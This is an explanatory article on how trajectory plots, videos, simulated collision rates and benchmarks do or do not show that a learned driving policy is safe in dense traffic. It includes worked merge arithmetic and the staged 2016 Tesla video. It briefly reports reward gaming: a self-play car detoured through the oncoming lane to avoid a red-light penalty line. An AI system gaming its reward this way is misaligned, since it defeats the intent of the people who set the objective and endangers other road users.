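# Is a learned driving policy safe in congested traffic? What trajectory plots, collision rates and road data can show

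## What is a learned driving policy, and why is congested traffic hard for it?

A learned driving policy is a computer program trained to turn what a car observes of the road into steering and speed. Older systems instead follow rules that engineers wrote. The observations may be camera images, laser or radar readings, a map and a route. Some policies output steering and throttle directly, while others output a short planned path that a separate controller follows. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that paths have become the usual output, partly because engineers can check a path for collisions before the car drives it. Researchers and companies now claim that such policies avoid collisions even in dense traffic, citing plots, videos, simulated collision rates, near-miss measures and road records.

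Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe one learned driving policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and they hope to run it one day on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Ten times a second, the program receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects and the positions of the nearest 200 pieces of road, then picks one acceleration and one steering angle from a short list. It has roughly 600,000 adjustable numbers, which is very few by current standards. None of them is a written rule about merging, so evidence about the safety of such a program has to come mostly from watching it drive.

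### Imitation, reward and self-play

Imitation is the most common way to train a policy. Engineers collect pairs of an observation o and the action a that a human driver took, then adjust the policy π to give those actions a high probability by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs. A well-known weakness is that human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings hold few examples of a car half a metre off it. A policy that drifts there has had little training on such situations, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

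Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. The policy drives in a simulator, collects rewards and penalties, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher totals. The score can be simple. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing otherwise. A policy trained this way makes its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them. But it learns to maximise the reward as written. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing a line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane that enters the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the line.

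Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive many or all of the vehicles. The copies improve as the policy improves, and nobody has to write a separate model of how they drive. Self-play also takes little compute for the amount of driving it simulates. Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving. However, the copies can settle on conventions that work only among themselves. A reward for arriving safely does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025), another self-play study, lists this divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

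The three methods can be combined. When Cornelisse and colleagues added 30 minutes of human driving to self-play as an anchor, the policy caused a collision with replayed human traffic in 0.7% of test scenarios, down from 2.1%, but it left the road in 1.4%, up from 0.6%.

### What a test consists of

The ego vehicle is the car that the policy under test controls. All other road users make up the background traffic. They may replay a recording, follow a formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model (which sets a simulated car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and that car's speed), run learned policies, or be real people. An episode is one simulated run, from a starting situation to success, failure or timeout. Episodes last 9 seconds in the work of Cornelisse and colleagues, and training episodes last 20 to 40 seconds in that of Sisask and colleagues, so "no collision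 in this episode" usually means no collision in less than a minute of driving.

An open-loop test compares the path the policy plans with the path a human driver took in a recording, without executing the plan. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle goes where the policy steers it, and the next observation comes from the position it reaches. Only a closed-loop test can expose compounding errors, and it needs background traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle to show whether another driver would have braked.

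*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight methods on two benchmarks: NAVSIM, an open-loop test that scores plans on real recordings in which the traffic does not react, and Bench2Drive, which is closed-loop. The overall scores put the methods in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement). NAVSIM's collision score, which a reader interested in safety would look at first, was a weaker predictor of closed-loop success. Its correlation was 0.45, and with only eight methods, that is hard to tell from no relation at all. Progress along the route predicted closed-loop success much better, at 0.83, though part of this may be an artefact, since the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving and timeouts.

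Harder tests give similar results. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, cites a closed-loop benchmark of 28 kinds of safety-critical events. The best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. Better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results on this benchmark. Because these events are harder than everyday driving, the percentages don't measure safety in ordinary traffic.

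### What changes when the gaps close

Congested traffic here means traffic with gaps so short that progress often depends on another driver making room. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) studies cars that move at around 5 m/s with gaps that can be below 2 m. At that spacing, a driver who wants to merge has to create a gap by getting someone else to yield. Isele (2019) points out in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* that planners searching for a large enough gap may wait indefinitely.

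Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the general form of this difficulty for robots among pedestrians and called it the freezing robot problem. In complex enough surroundings, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, although a workable path usually exists. Poor prediction was the natural explanation. If the robot is unsure where each person will be in five seconds, the regions it must avoid grow until they cover the floor, so much of the earlier work tried to make the forecasts more precise.

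Trautman (2013), in the thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more precise forecasts cannot solve the problem. The planner he considers picks the robot path f that minimises an expected cost, which is the path's length plus penalties for collisions with any of n people. If the planner knew exactly which paths z₁, …, zₙ those people would take, the expectation would drop out and it would minimise c(f, z₁, …, zₙ). Each additional person's path takes up more of the fixed floor area, so as n grows, the best remaining path gets longer or runs into somebody, and its cost rises without limit. Adding uncertainty back only spreads the people's possible positions over more of the floor. The argument applies when the crowd is dense enough to fill the space, and Trautman grants that good forecasts do help in sparser crowds.

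The mistake is to treat other people's paths as fixed before the robot moves. People in a crowd adjust to each other, and a robot can rely on some of that, but Trautman considers a planner that assumes everybody will give way aggressive and potentially dangerous. He recommends forecasting everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's, and revising the forecast when a particular person does not cooperate. In 488 runs in a university dining hall, his planner did about as well as human operators with a remote control at close to one person per square metre, while a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Road traffic is probably less forgiving than a crowd of pedestrians, because a car cannot move directly sideways.

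### One merge by hand

Suppose the cars in a slow lane are each 4 m long, 2 m apart and moving at 5 m/s. The ego vehicle, also 4 m long, travels beside them at the same speed on a ramp that will soon end. Car A is in front of the target gap, car B is behind the gap, and car C is behind B.

Suppose the ego vehicle's planner has a perfect forecast of what the other vehicles would do in its absence, which is to carry on at 5 m/s. The ego vehicle is 4 m long and needs some clearance, say 1 m at each end, so it needs a 6 m gap, but the gap beside it is only 2 m. Speeding up or slowing down only brings it alongside another 2 m gap, and if it stops, a new gap of the same size passes every 1.2 seconds. The only path without a collision ends with the ego vehicle stopped at the end of the ramp.

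B can widen the gap by slowing from 5 to 4 m/s over one second, holding that speed for three seconds, and taking one more second to return to 5 m/s. It then has lost 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 4 m relative to A, so the gap is 6 m. The ego vehicle fits after five seconds and 25 m of ramp, plus the time and distance needed to move sideways. B arrives 0.8 seconds later than it would have. C has to react too, because at an unchanged speed it would hit B after 2.5 seconds.

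If B does not react, the gap after five seconds is still 2 m, and an ego vehicle that moves over on schedule causes a crash. The ego vehicle therefore has to find out what B will do before it commits to the lane change. It can edge towards the lane marking and watch. If B yields as above, the gap measures 3.5 m after two seconds; if it still measures 2 m, the ego vehicle should move back into its own lane. Isele's planner likewise rejects any move that leaves no way out if the other driver refuses to yield, even when the move would probably succeed. The simulated drivers he tests against may yield, ignore the ego vehicle, accelerate to close the gap, or block at first and then yield.

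The effect can occur even when gaps are not short. *Feedback Enhanced Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives an example in which the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s and trying to merge into a lane where one car is 20 m ahead of it and another is 20 m behind, both travelling at 20 m/s. If the planner predicts that both cars will hold their speed, it finds no safe lane change and may miss the merge. The lane change becomes possible if the prediction allows for the rear car to slow down.

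A learned policy need not contain an explicit forecast, so the proof about planners does not apply to it directly. It still has to learn when B will yield, and it can learn that only from the traffic it trained on. Learned policies also freeze in practice. Guan and colleagues warn that a model with too much weight on short-term collision avoidance may freeze or crawl, and *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) treats stalling as one of three practically important failures of learned planners. In the simulator tests of Sisask and colleagues, the ego vehicle got stuck in 17% of scenarios. Sometimes it had pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one; the two braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the situation. The same study attributes some of the policies' failures to relying too much on others to cooperate, so a policy can evidently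 have both faults. A low collision count can be a symptom of freezing, because a car that never merges rarely hits anyone.

### Three claims

When people write that a policy is safe in dense traffic, they may mean that the ego vehicle entered a lane once without a collision. They may mean that the policy rarely collides in a particular simulator, measured over many episodes with a chosen set of starting positions and background drivers. Or they may mean that it is safe enough for a particular road, which depends on real drivers, real sensors and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

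In the merge above, one success shows only that the policy coped with B's behavior on that occasion. How often B yields in a simulator depends on the settings or on the model that drives B, while how often drivers yield at a particular junction has to be measured there, so a policy that succeeds in simulation may still be unsafe at that junction. Conversely, a policy fit for the road may collide in a simulator that replays recordings, because, as Cornelisse and colleagues note, a replayed car keeps to its recorded path and can hit the ego vehicle from behind.

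Sisask and colleagues cite a figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. This is impressive evidence, but only about driving in a simulator among copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues built a similar system and concluded that its collision rate was still too high for real streets, where they hoped to use it. They add that their policies trained with perfect knowledge of every nearby object, which no real car has. Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019), whose policy in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* merges through gaps of 0.5 to 3 m in simulation, write that they cannot guarantee collision-free execution. The following sections discuss what evidence each of these three claims needs, starting with a plot or video of a single manoeuvre, which is the easiest kind to produce.

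## What can a trajectory plot or a video show, and what can it not?

A trajectory plot shows where each vehicle was during one run, usually from above, with each car's path drawn as a line or a row of rectangles. If the marks along a path are one second apart, the distance between them gives the speed, so a car moving at 5 m/s leaves marks 5 m apart. Without time marks, a reader cannot tell whether two crossing paths were a near miss or two cars that passed the same spot ten seconds apart. Lines also don't show how wide the cars are. Two cars side by side, each 2 m wide, touch when the lines through their centres are 2 m apart.

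For a merge, a time-distance plot is easier to read. It has time on the horizontal axis and distance along the lane on the vertical axis, so each car is a rising line whose slope is its speed. The vertical distance between two lines, less one car length, is the gap between the bumpers. In the merge worked out earlier, the lines of cars A and B start 6 m apart, which is a 4 m car length plus a 2 m gap. B's line becomes less steep as B slows, and after five seconds the lines are 10 m apart. The ego vehicle's line then enters between them. A reader can check that the ego vehicle had 1 m to spare at each end and that B braked gently, at 1 m/s².

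The plot does not show why B slowed down. B may follow a rule that makes room for any car at the edge of the lane. It may yield in only one run out of five, including this one. Or it may be replaying a recording in which a human driver slowed for some other reason. The plot looks the same in each case. It also leaves out how many merges the researchers ran, how they picked this one and which starting positions they never tried.

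A plot of one successful merge proves that the policy can get through a 2 m gap in that simulator, which is a useful result if people doubted it was possible. A plot of one crash also disproves the claim that the policy never crashes there. But neither plot shows how often the policy merges or crashes, because that requires counting the outcomes of all the runs.

### Choosing the examples

Suppose a policy fails in one episode out of five, which would be far too often on a real road. If a researcher plots three episodes picked at random, the probability that all three are successful is 0.8³, or 51%. If the researcher picks them after seeing the results, they can all be successful as long as at least three runs succeeded, which is almost certain after ten runs. Selection can hide the failures of a much worse policy too. If a policy fails four times out of five, three randomly picked episodes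 will all be successful less than 1% of the time, but 50 runs will include at least three successes with a probability of 99.9%.

A second policy might fail only once in 1,000 episodes. Three randomly chosen plots would all be clean with a probability of 51% under the first policy and 99.7% under the second, so three clean plots are weak evidence for the second policy, favouring it by about two to one. If the plots are hand-picked, three clean ones are practically certain under either policy, so they don't help distinguish the two.

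Selection can be unintentional, and it can happen before the run starts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two shirt-folding policies for robot arms, each run five times from each of five starting positions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of their runs. Both succeeded every time from three of the positions but mostly failed from a fourth. A video filmed at one of the three easy positions would accurately show how the policy performs there but give a misleading impression of the task as a whole. Conditions that nobody thinks to mention can also matter. One of the policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the positions, but it failed in all 8 runs from the same four after the lab was reorganised.

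A clip that ends too early can also leave out a failure. A pancake-flipping policy in the same study flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the whole task in only 4, so a clip that stopped after the flip would look faultless. Similarly, if a video of a merge in dense traffic stops as the ego vehicle enters the lane, the viewer can't tell whether car C, behind the driver who yielded, braked in time.

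### A staged demonstration

The best-known misleading demonstration of self-driving is probably a video that Tesla released in October 2016. Fortune (2023) describes nearly four minutes of footage in which a car handles side streets, a highway and a parking lot while the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. According to the opening text, he was there only for legal reasons. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself".

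In July 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company had made a video promoting self-driving. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* gives details from a transcript that Reuters saw. The car followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped in 3D. Drivers had to take over in test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said that the video did not show what customers' cars could do at the time and that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

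That defence is close to what one successful run can establish, since the car presumably did drive that route on that occasion. Viewers also needed to know the number of attempts, and a public filing gives some idea of it. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, reports that Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles about 182 disengagements (occasions when a human driver had to take over) in 550 miles of autonomous driving in 2016, or one every three miles. All but a handful occurred over a long weekend in October, "possibly" during the filming of a promotional video. The link to this video is therefore likely but unproven. BloombergNEF noted that the filing lists no collisions, but the filing covers public roads, so it would not include a collision with the fence in Tesla's own parking lot.

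### The counts behind the Tartu demonstration

The self-play study from Tartu also links to a demonstration in its abstract and prints several example paths. To find out why their system did worse than Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025), Sisask and colleagues also watched their system's failures one by one and counted them. They then built test scenes for particular traffic rules.

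Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, 62% occurred when the junction was empty or the ego vehicle had no need to interact with anyone. In another 24%, the ego vehicle stopped to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had apparently learned to stop for cars but not for signs, which is unsurprising because its reward contained no penalty for crossing a stop line.

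About 84% of the 110 red-light violations occurred because training and CARLA define a violation differently. In training, a car lost points if it touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The remaining violations came from the detours through the oncoming lane described in the previous section. The total alone made the policy look more reckless than it was, and readers could not have learned about the detours from it. These percentages are shares of violations, not junctions, so we can't use them to work out how often the policy runs a red light.

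The main policy was involved in 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA:

- Five were side-swipes.
- Three happened while the ego vehicle was overtaking in the oncoming lane.
- Two happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop.
- In three, a simulated car ran into it from behind.
- One was a head-on crash with a car that had strayed into oncoming traffic.
- One run started with the ego vehicle already in a collision.

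At least the last two cases, and probably the three rear-end ones, reveal little about the policy. A plot of any one of the 15 cases could make the policy look blameless or dangerous.

In a second simulator, Waymax, the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Sisask and colleagues attributed 20% of the 56 failures they examined there to a vehicle that appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle, which no driver could have avoided. In 32%, the ego vehicle clipped the edge of the road. In 38%, the failures that matter most in dense traffic, the ego vehicle left too little room when passing, hit a vehicle that braked, or moved into a lane another vehicle was using.

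The constructed scenes are better evidence of whether the policy follows rules, because the total number of cases is known. In 128 of them the ego vehicle had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and it turned from the wrong lane only once. The example plots show one left turn and one right turn, which is too few to establish that the policy handles them differently. Across the full set, it changed lanes almost immediately in around 90% of cases for right turns, but for left turns it waited until 1 to 3 seconds before the turn. Waiting that long is harmless on an empty road, but it leaves very little time to find a gap in congested traffic.

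Another 63 scenes put one vehicle on a main road and another on a side road behind a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. The policy seems to have driven both. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, which should have yielded.

Sisask and colleagues then repeated all 63 scenes with the stop lines hidden from the policy. The yielding changed in only one scene, where the vehicle behind the line yielded only when the line was hidden. They conclude that the tests provide no evidence that the policy uses the line. In the other 41% of the original scenes, a plot would have shown a car approaching a stop line, slowing down and letting the main-road traffic pass. Any viewer would think the car was obeying the line, yet it does the same with the line hidden. A plot shows what happened, but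 finding out why requires rerunning the scene with one thing changed. Likewise, finding out why car B slowed down in the merge would require rerunning that scene without the ego vehicle.

The last 64 scenes involved a pedestrian at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian waited at the roadside, the ego vehicle stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian walked across, the vehicle stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count driving behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. Counting only stops before the crosswalk gives 14%. Both definitions are defensible, and a plot of one crossing can't show whether the vehicle succeeded until someone defines success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had the same difficulty when three of them watched a robot empty a cup of ice into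 a sink and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success.

### One braking car, two policies

Papers often use a figure to compare a new method with an old one. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy trained through self-play to drive from camera images with one trained by behaviour cloning, or imitation. In one figure, each policy approaches a car that slows to a stop. The self-play policy slows down and steers around it, while the cloned policy keeps going straight and hits it from behind. Rowe and colleagues think the crash shows a limitation of cloning, which is that the policy never learns to brake and go around because the moments before a sudden stop are rare in human recordings.

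The explanation is plausible, but one scene is not enough evidence for it. Rowe and colleagues tested on 345 scenes in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. If two equally good policies each failed in 20% of those scenes, independently of each other, the first would succeed where the second failed in about 55 scenes, and the reverse would happen in about 55 others. A figure showing one of these scenes could therefore make either policy look better.

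Rowe and colleagues don't specify which versions of the DrivoR network the figure compares. The labels are "Self-Play Trained DrivoR" and "BC Trained DrivoR", where BC stands for behaviour cloning. But the study includes one version that proposes 64 paths and picks the best, another that outputs a single path, and cloned versions of both. They also don't name the simulator or explain why they chose this scene.

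Another experiment in the study tests the explanation better. It kept the single-path network and varied only how the network trained in the study's own simulator. Cloning scored 18.6 on HUGSIM's driving score, which combines collisions, leaving the road, comfort and progress. The score rose to 30.1 when a teacher policy corrected the network in situations that its own driving led to, and to 33.2 when the network also controlled the other vehicles, as in self-play. Most of the improvement came from the network's practice on its own mistakes, and self-play added about 3 points. The result supports the general claim about cloning, although the score doesn't isolate rear-end crashes.

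The study also reports that the average speed at collision over the full HUGSIM set was 5.27 m/s for DrivoR and 1.95 m/s for Gigapixel-DrivoR. Both averages are for the version of the policy that picks among 64 paths. DrivoR learned from human driving, while Gigapixel-DrivoR learned to drive in self-play and then adapted to real camera images. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car has about seven times as much at the higher speed. These averages are a useful addition to the figure because they cover every scene in the set.

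Average collision speed can improve while the driving gets worse, because it doesn't measure how often collisions happen. Suppose one policy has 10 collisions at 5 m/s, and another has the same 10 plus 20 more at 0.5 m/s. The second policy crashes three times as often, but its average collision speed is 2 m/s instead of 5 m/s. And if the reported speed is the ego vehicle's own, a collision in which another car hits the stationary ego vehicle counts as 0 m/s.

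This possibility matters here because the self-play policy often stood still. Rowe and colleagues computed the speeds to explain why the cloned policy scored higher than the self-play policy, 32.5 to 21.6, in HUGSIM's Extreme tier, where the other cars try to cause collisions. Watching the runs, they saw that the cloned policy drove fast enough to outrun the cars trying to hit it, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. They conclude that the cloned policy scored higher because it drove less safely. The speeds fit that reading, but getting stuck among aggressive drivers is also a failure, known as freezing.

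In Rowe and colleagues' results, the cloned policy scores higher than the self-play policy in both the Extreme tier and the Easy tier (73.3 to 67.4), although they describe Extreme as the only tier where it did better. The two are nearly level in the Hard tier, so the self-play policy's higher overall score, 38.5 to 35.7, comes from the Medium tier, where it leads 51.9 to 34.6. A reader who saw only the figure of the braking car would expect the self-play policy's advantage to be much more uniform across tiers.

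### What watching is good for

Researchers should still look at individual runs. Nobody could have found the red-light detour in a table of totals. Once Sisask and colleagues saw it, the fault in the reward was obvious, and so was the option of adding an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. One example is enough to show that the reward permits the behaviour, though how often it happens affects how urgent the repair is.

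Researchers can also use plots to find explanations to test. The Tartu policy left its route in 45% of CARLA scenarios, usually by going the wrong way at a junction. In one plotted failure, the ego vehicle starts to turn right, meets stopped vehicles blocking the way, and returns to the main road. After reviewing some of the scenarios, Sisask and colleagues think blocked turns like this are a frequent cause of the policy leaving its route, but they did not count them, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, it would matter a great deal in a traffic jam.

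Descriptions of failures can distinguish policies with similar success rates. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies place an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the other in 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from not grasping the bar or dropping it too early. The second policy always picked up the bar, and its six failures came from not putting it on the tray. An engineer would repair these two policies in different ways. Likewise, two driving policies that each complete 90% of merges are very different if one crashes in the remaining 10% and the other waits at the end of the ramp.

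### How to make examples stronger

The easiest improvement is to choose the selection rule before the test, for instance by having a random number generator pick the episodes to plot. The 51% calculation then applies, and readers can treat the plots as a sample, though a very small one. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13.9%, at 95% confidence.

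Readers learn more from plots of the worst cases. If researchers run 1,000 merges and plot the five with the smallest gaps, readers also know that the gaps in the other 995 were at least as large. Researchers should rank the runs in ways that would expose each possible failure. A car that never leaves the ramp keeps large gaps, so the paper should also plot the runs with the longest waits.

The examples should also come from different scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested, not how many attempts were made. Similarly, twenty merges on one ramp among the same simulated drivers are poor evidence about other ramps, even if they all look good.

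For comparisons between policies, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the success criteria in advance and having someone else judge the runs without knowing which policy is in control. Both policies should start from matching positions, which is difficult with real robots but easy in a simulator. Reports should give the number of runs as well as percentages, and describe common and surprising failures, including how often they occurred, with images or video. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calls this the field's reference protocol and agrees with it, but notes that it doesn't specify how many runs to do.

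Kress-Gazit and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the data from their evaluation runs, which they say is uncommon. For a driving policy, the data would be the position and speed of every vehicle in every episode, including the failures, and the settings of the background traffic. Readers could then choose their own examples. If the policy and the simulator were also public, readers could rerun a plotted merge with a car B that does not yield.

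## What does a collision rate in simulated dense traffic measure?

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the amount of driving. Researchers choose what counts as a collision and how to measure the driving, and these choices can change the rate by a factor of ten.

### Per hour, per kilometre or per episode

Suppose a policy averages 10 km/h in stop-and-go traffic and 100 km/h on an open motorway, and has one collision per 1,000 hours in each. The collision rates per hour are equal. But in 1,000 hours the car covers 10,000 km in stop-and-go traffic and 100,000 km on the motorway, so it collides ten times as often per kilometre in stop-and-go traffic.

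Both rates are correct, but the rate per kilometre is the better guide for a passenger with a fixed journey. The risk of a collision over ten kilometres is 1 in 1,000 in the jam and 1 in 10,000 on the open motorway. A policy can also lower its hourly rate just by driving more slowly. If it halves its speed and still collides once every 10,000 km, it has half as many collisions per hour.

Simulation studies usually report the share of episodes that contain a collision, which depends on how long the episodes are. With 60-second episodes, a rate of 2% means about one collision in every 50 minutes of driving, or every 60 km at 20 m/s. If the same policy drove in 10-minute episodes and the risk per minute stayed constant, about 18% of them would contain a collision.

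In dense traffic, much of the risk comes from particular manoeuvres, so some researchers count collisions per manoeuvre. *Trust-MARL* (2025), a study of cooperative merging from motorway ramps, reports that 10.5% of merges result in "conflict" when only simulated human drivers are on the road. In the same sentence, it calls the equivalent figure for fully automated traffic, 5.2%, a "collision rate". Real drivers don't crash in one merge out of ten, so either the 10.5% includes near misses or the simulated drivers are far worse than real ones.

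*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the number of vehicles that had at least one collision by the number that departed. If 1,000 cars depart and two of them hit each other, the rate is 0.2%, although there was only one crash. A car that crashes twice is still counted once. This rate describes the traffic as a whole, including the simulated human drivers, so it isn't comparable with the collision rate of a single ego vehicle.

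### What counts as a collision, and whose fault it is

A count of all contacts gives a bump at walking pace the same weight as a crash at motorway speed. Many contacts in stop-and-go traffic would be slow, so a policy could have a high contact rate but very few severe impacts. Rowe and colleagues reported average collision speed, which gives some idea of severity, but a count for each speed range would be more informative.

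Some definitions of a collision include events without contact. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) gives its policy a penalty of e^−(δ − δ₀) for each car in the controlled vehicle's lane, where δ is the distance to that car and δ₀ is a minimum safe distance. When δ falls to δ₀, the penalty reaches 1 and the paper treats this as a collision, even if the cars never touch. It does not state whether the collision counts in its results follow the same rule.

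Fault is harder to define than contact. In the merge worked out earlier, suppose the ego vehicle cuts in just ahead of car B, and B brakes too late and hits it from behind. B is at fault if we blame whoever ran into the other car, but the ego vehicle is at fault if we blame whoever left their lane. *AuthSim* (2025), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, sorts collisions by whether the ego vehicle hit another car or another car hit it. This is useful, but it doesn't show who was at fault, especially when the ego vehicle has to force its way into small gaps.

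The rule for which collisions to count can change the total a lot. For the main policy of Sisask and colleagues, leaving out the five CARLA collisions that are probably weak evidence about the policy would cut the count from 15 to 10.

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, a longer account of their work, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) turn on all safety mechanisms for the other cars and turn them off for the ego vehicle, then conclude that the ego vehicle must have caused any collision. That inference is reasonable in SUMO, an established traffic simulator whose cars brake for obstacles. It is less convincing in the simpler simulator they also use, where the other cars hold a constant speed, so a car behind the ego vehicle won't brake even when a human driver easily could.

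### Merging through gaps shorter than a car

In a 2019 experiment, Saxena and colleagues simulated congested traffic with 60 cars, each 4 m long, on a three-lane road with gaps of 0.5 to 3 m. The ego vehicle had to change lanes before it reached a dead end. Whenever it was beside another car and within that driver's field of view, the driver decided every 0.2 seconds whether to slow down, with a probability that depended on how cooperative the driver was. The target lane stayed full for the entire 40-second time limit, so the ego vehicle could not wait for the traffic to pass. An episode succeeded if the ego vehicle changed lanes in time and stayed in the new lane for at least 5 seconds.

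Saxena and colleagues compared their learned policy with planners that use model predictive control (MPC), which means that they compute a short path, drive the first step and then compute a new path. Two of these planners assumed that other cars would hold their speed, and braked fully if they found a collision in the part of the path they checked. One checked half of each path and the other a quarter. A third planner, SGAN+MPC, used a neural network to predict how nearby cars would move. The success rates were:

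| Traffic | Other drivers | Learned policy | MPC, checks half | MPC, checks a quarter | SGAN+MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop-and-go | Cooperative | 90% | 28.43% | 35.98% | no result |
| No stop-and-go | Mixed | 90.5% | 30.61% | 23.76% | no result |
| No stop-and-go | Aggressive | 87% | 22.73% | 17.58% | no result |
| Half the cars stop and go | Cooperative | 85.5% | 23.44% | 25.95% | 99% |
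| Half the cars stop and go | Mixed | 87% | 21.43% | 21.62% | 97% |
| Half the cars stop and go | Aggressive | 80% | 20.21% | 20.63% | 81% |

The learned policy clearly did better than the first two planners. The comparison with SGAN+MPC is less clear, because that planner only had to enter the lane, not stay in it for 5 seconds.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what policies can do, but they show how a success rate can leave out the collision rate. An episode counted as a failure if the ego vehicle hit another car, ran out of room before the dead end, left the road or ran out of time. The learned policy failed in 20% of episodes in the hardest setting, so its collision rate there could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

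According to Saxena and colleagues, a planner that checks too little of its path drives aggressively and crashes, while one that checks too much freezes. So the two simpler planners may have failed in different ways in the hardest setting, although both succeeded in about 20% of episodes.

Saxena and colleagues also tested rules that engineers commonly use in traffic simulation for following other cars and changing lanes. A car using these rules rarely started a lane change, so the researchers left it out of their tables. It might well have ranked best on collisions alone.

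The reported minimum distances between the ego vehicle and other cars cover only successful episodes. Among aggressive drivers without stop-and-go traffic, the average was 0.42 m for the planner that checked half its path and 0.30 m for the learned policy. The planner's larger average doesn't establish that it is safer, because it succeeded in only 23% of episodes and the average leaves out any crashes, which would count as 0 m. If half of each method's failures were crashes, including them would lower the averages to about 0.16 m for the planner and 0.28 m for the learned policy, reversing the order.

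The reported success rates also don't match the stated number of episodes. Saxena and colleagues state that they ran 100 episodes for each setting, which would make every success rate a whole percentage. A rate of 90.5% requires at least 200 episodes, and 28.43% would fit 29 successes out of 102. The explanation may be harmless, such as extra runs, but readers can't recover the counts.

A further test tried 60 combinations of car numbers and gap sizes. One of the simpler planners beat the learned policy in only one combination, with a success rate of 95% against 93.5%, where the gaps were 8 m. A 4 m car fits into such a gap with 2 m to spare at each end, so no other driver has to make room for it. We can infer little about sparser traffic from the learned policy's large advantage at gaps of 0.5 to 3 m, or about a jam from high success rates in sparser traffic.

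### Above the training density

Makantasis and colleagues tested a policy for a three-lane motorway at several densities. In their simpler simulator, the other cars drove at constant speeds of 12 to 17 m/s and never changed lanes, while the ego vehicle tried to reach 21 m/s. During training, one car entered the road every 2 seconds. They then ran 100 scenarios of 60 seconds at each of four densities:

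| One car enters every | Collisions | Collisions with position errors of ±5%, ±10%, ±15% | Time at desired speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 73% |
| 4 seconds | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 64% |
| 2 seconds (as in training) | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 62% |
| 1 second | 2 | 3, 4, 4 | 56% |

The policy had no collisions up to the density it trained on, and two at twice that density. Errors in the measured positions of other cars caused a few more. A comparison method that computed the best plan with full knowledge of the other cars' movements had no collisions at any density, so the policy's two collisions were probably avoidable.

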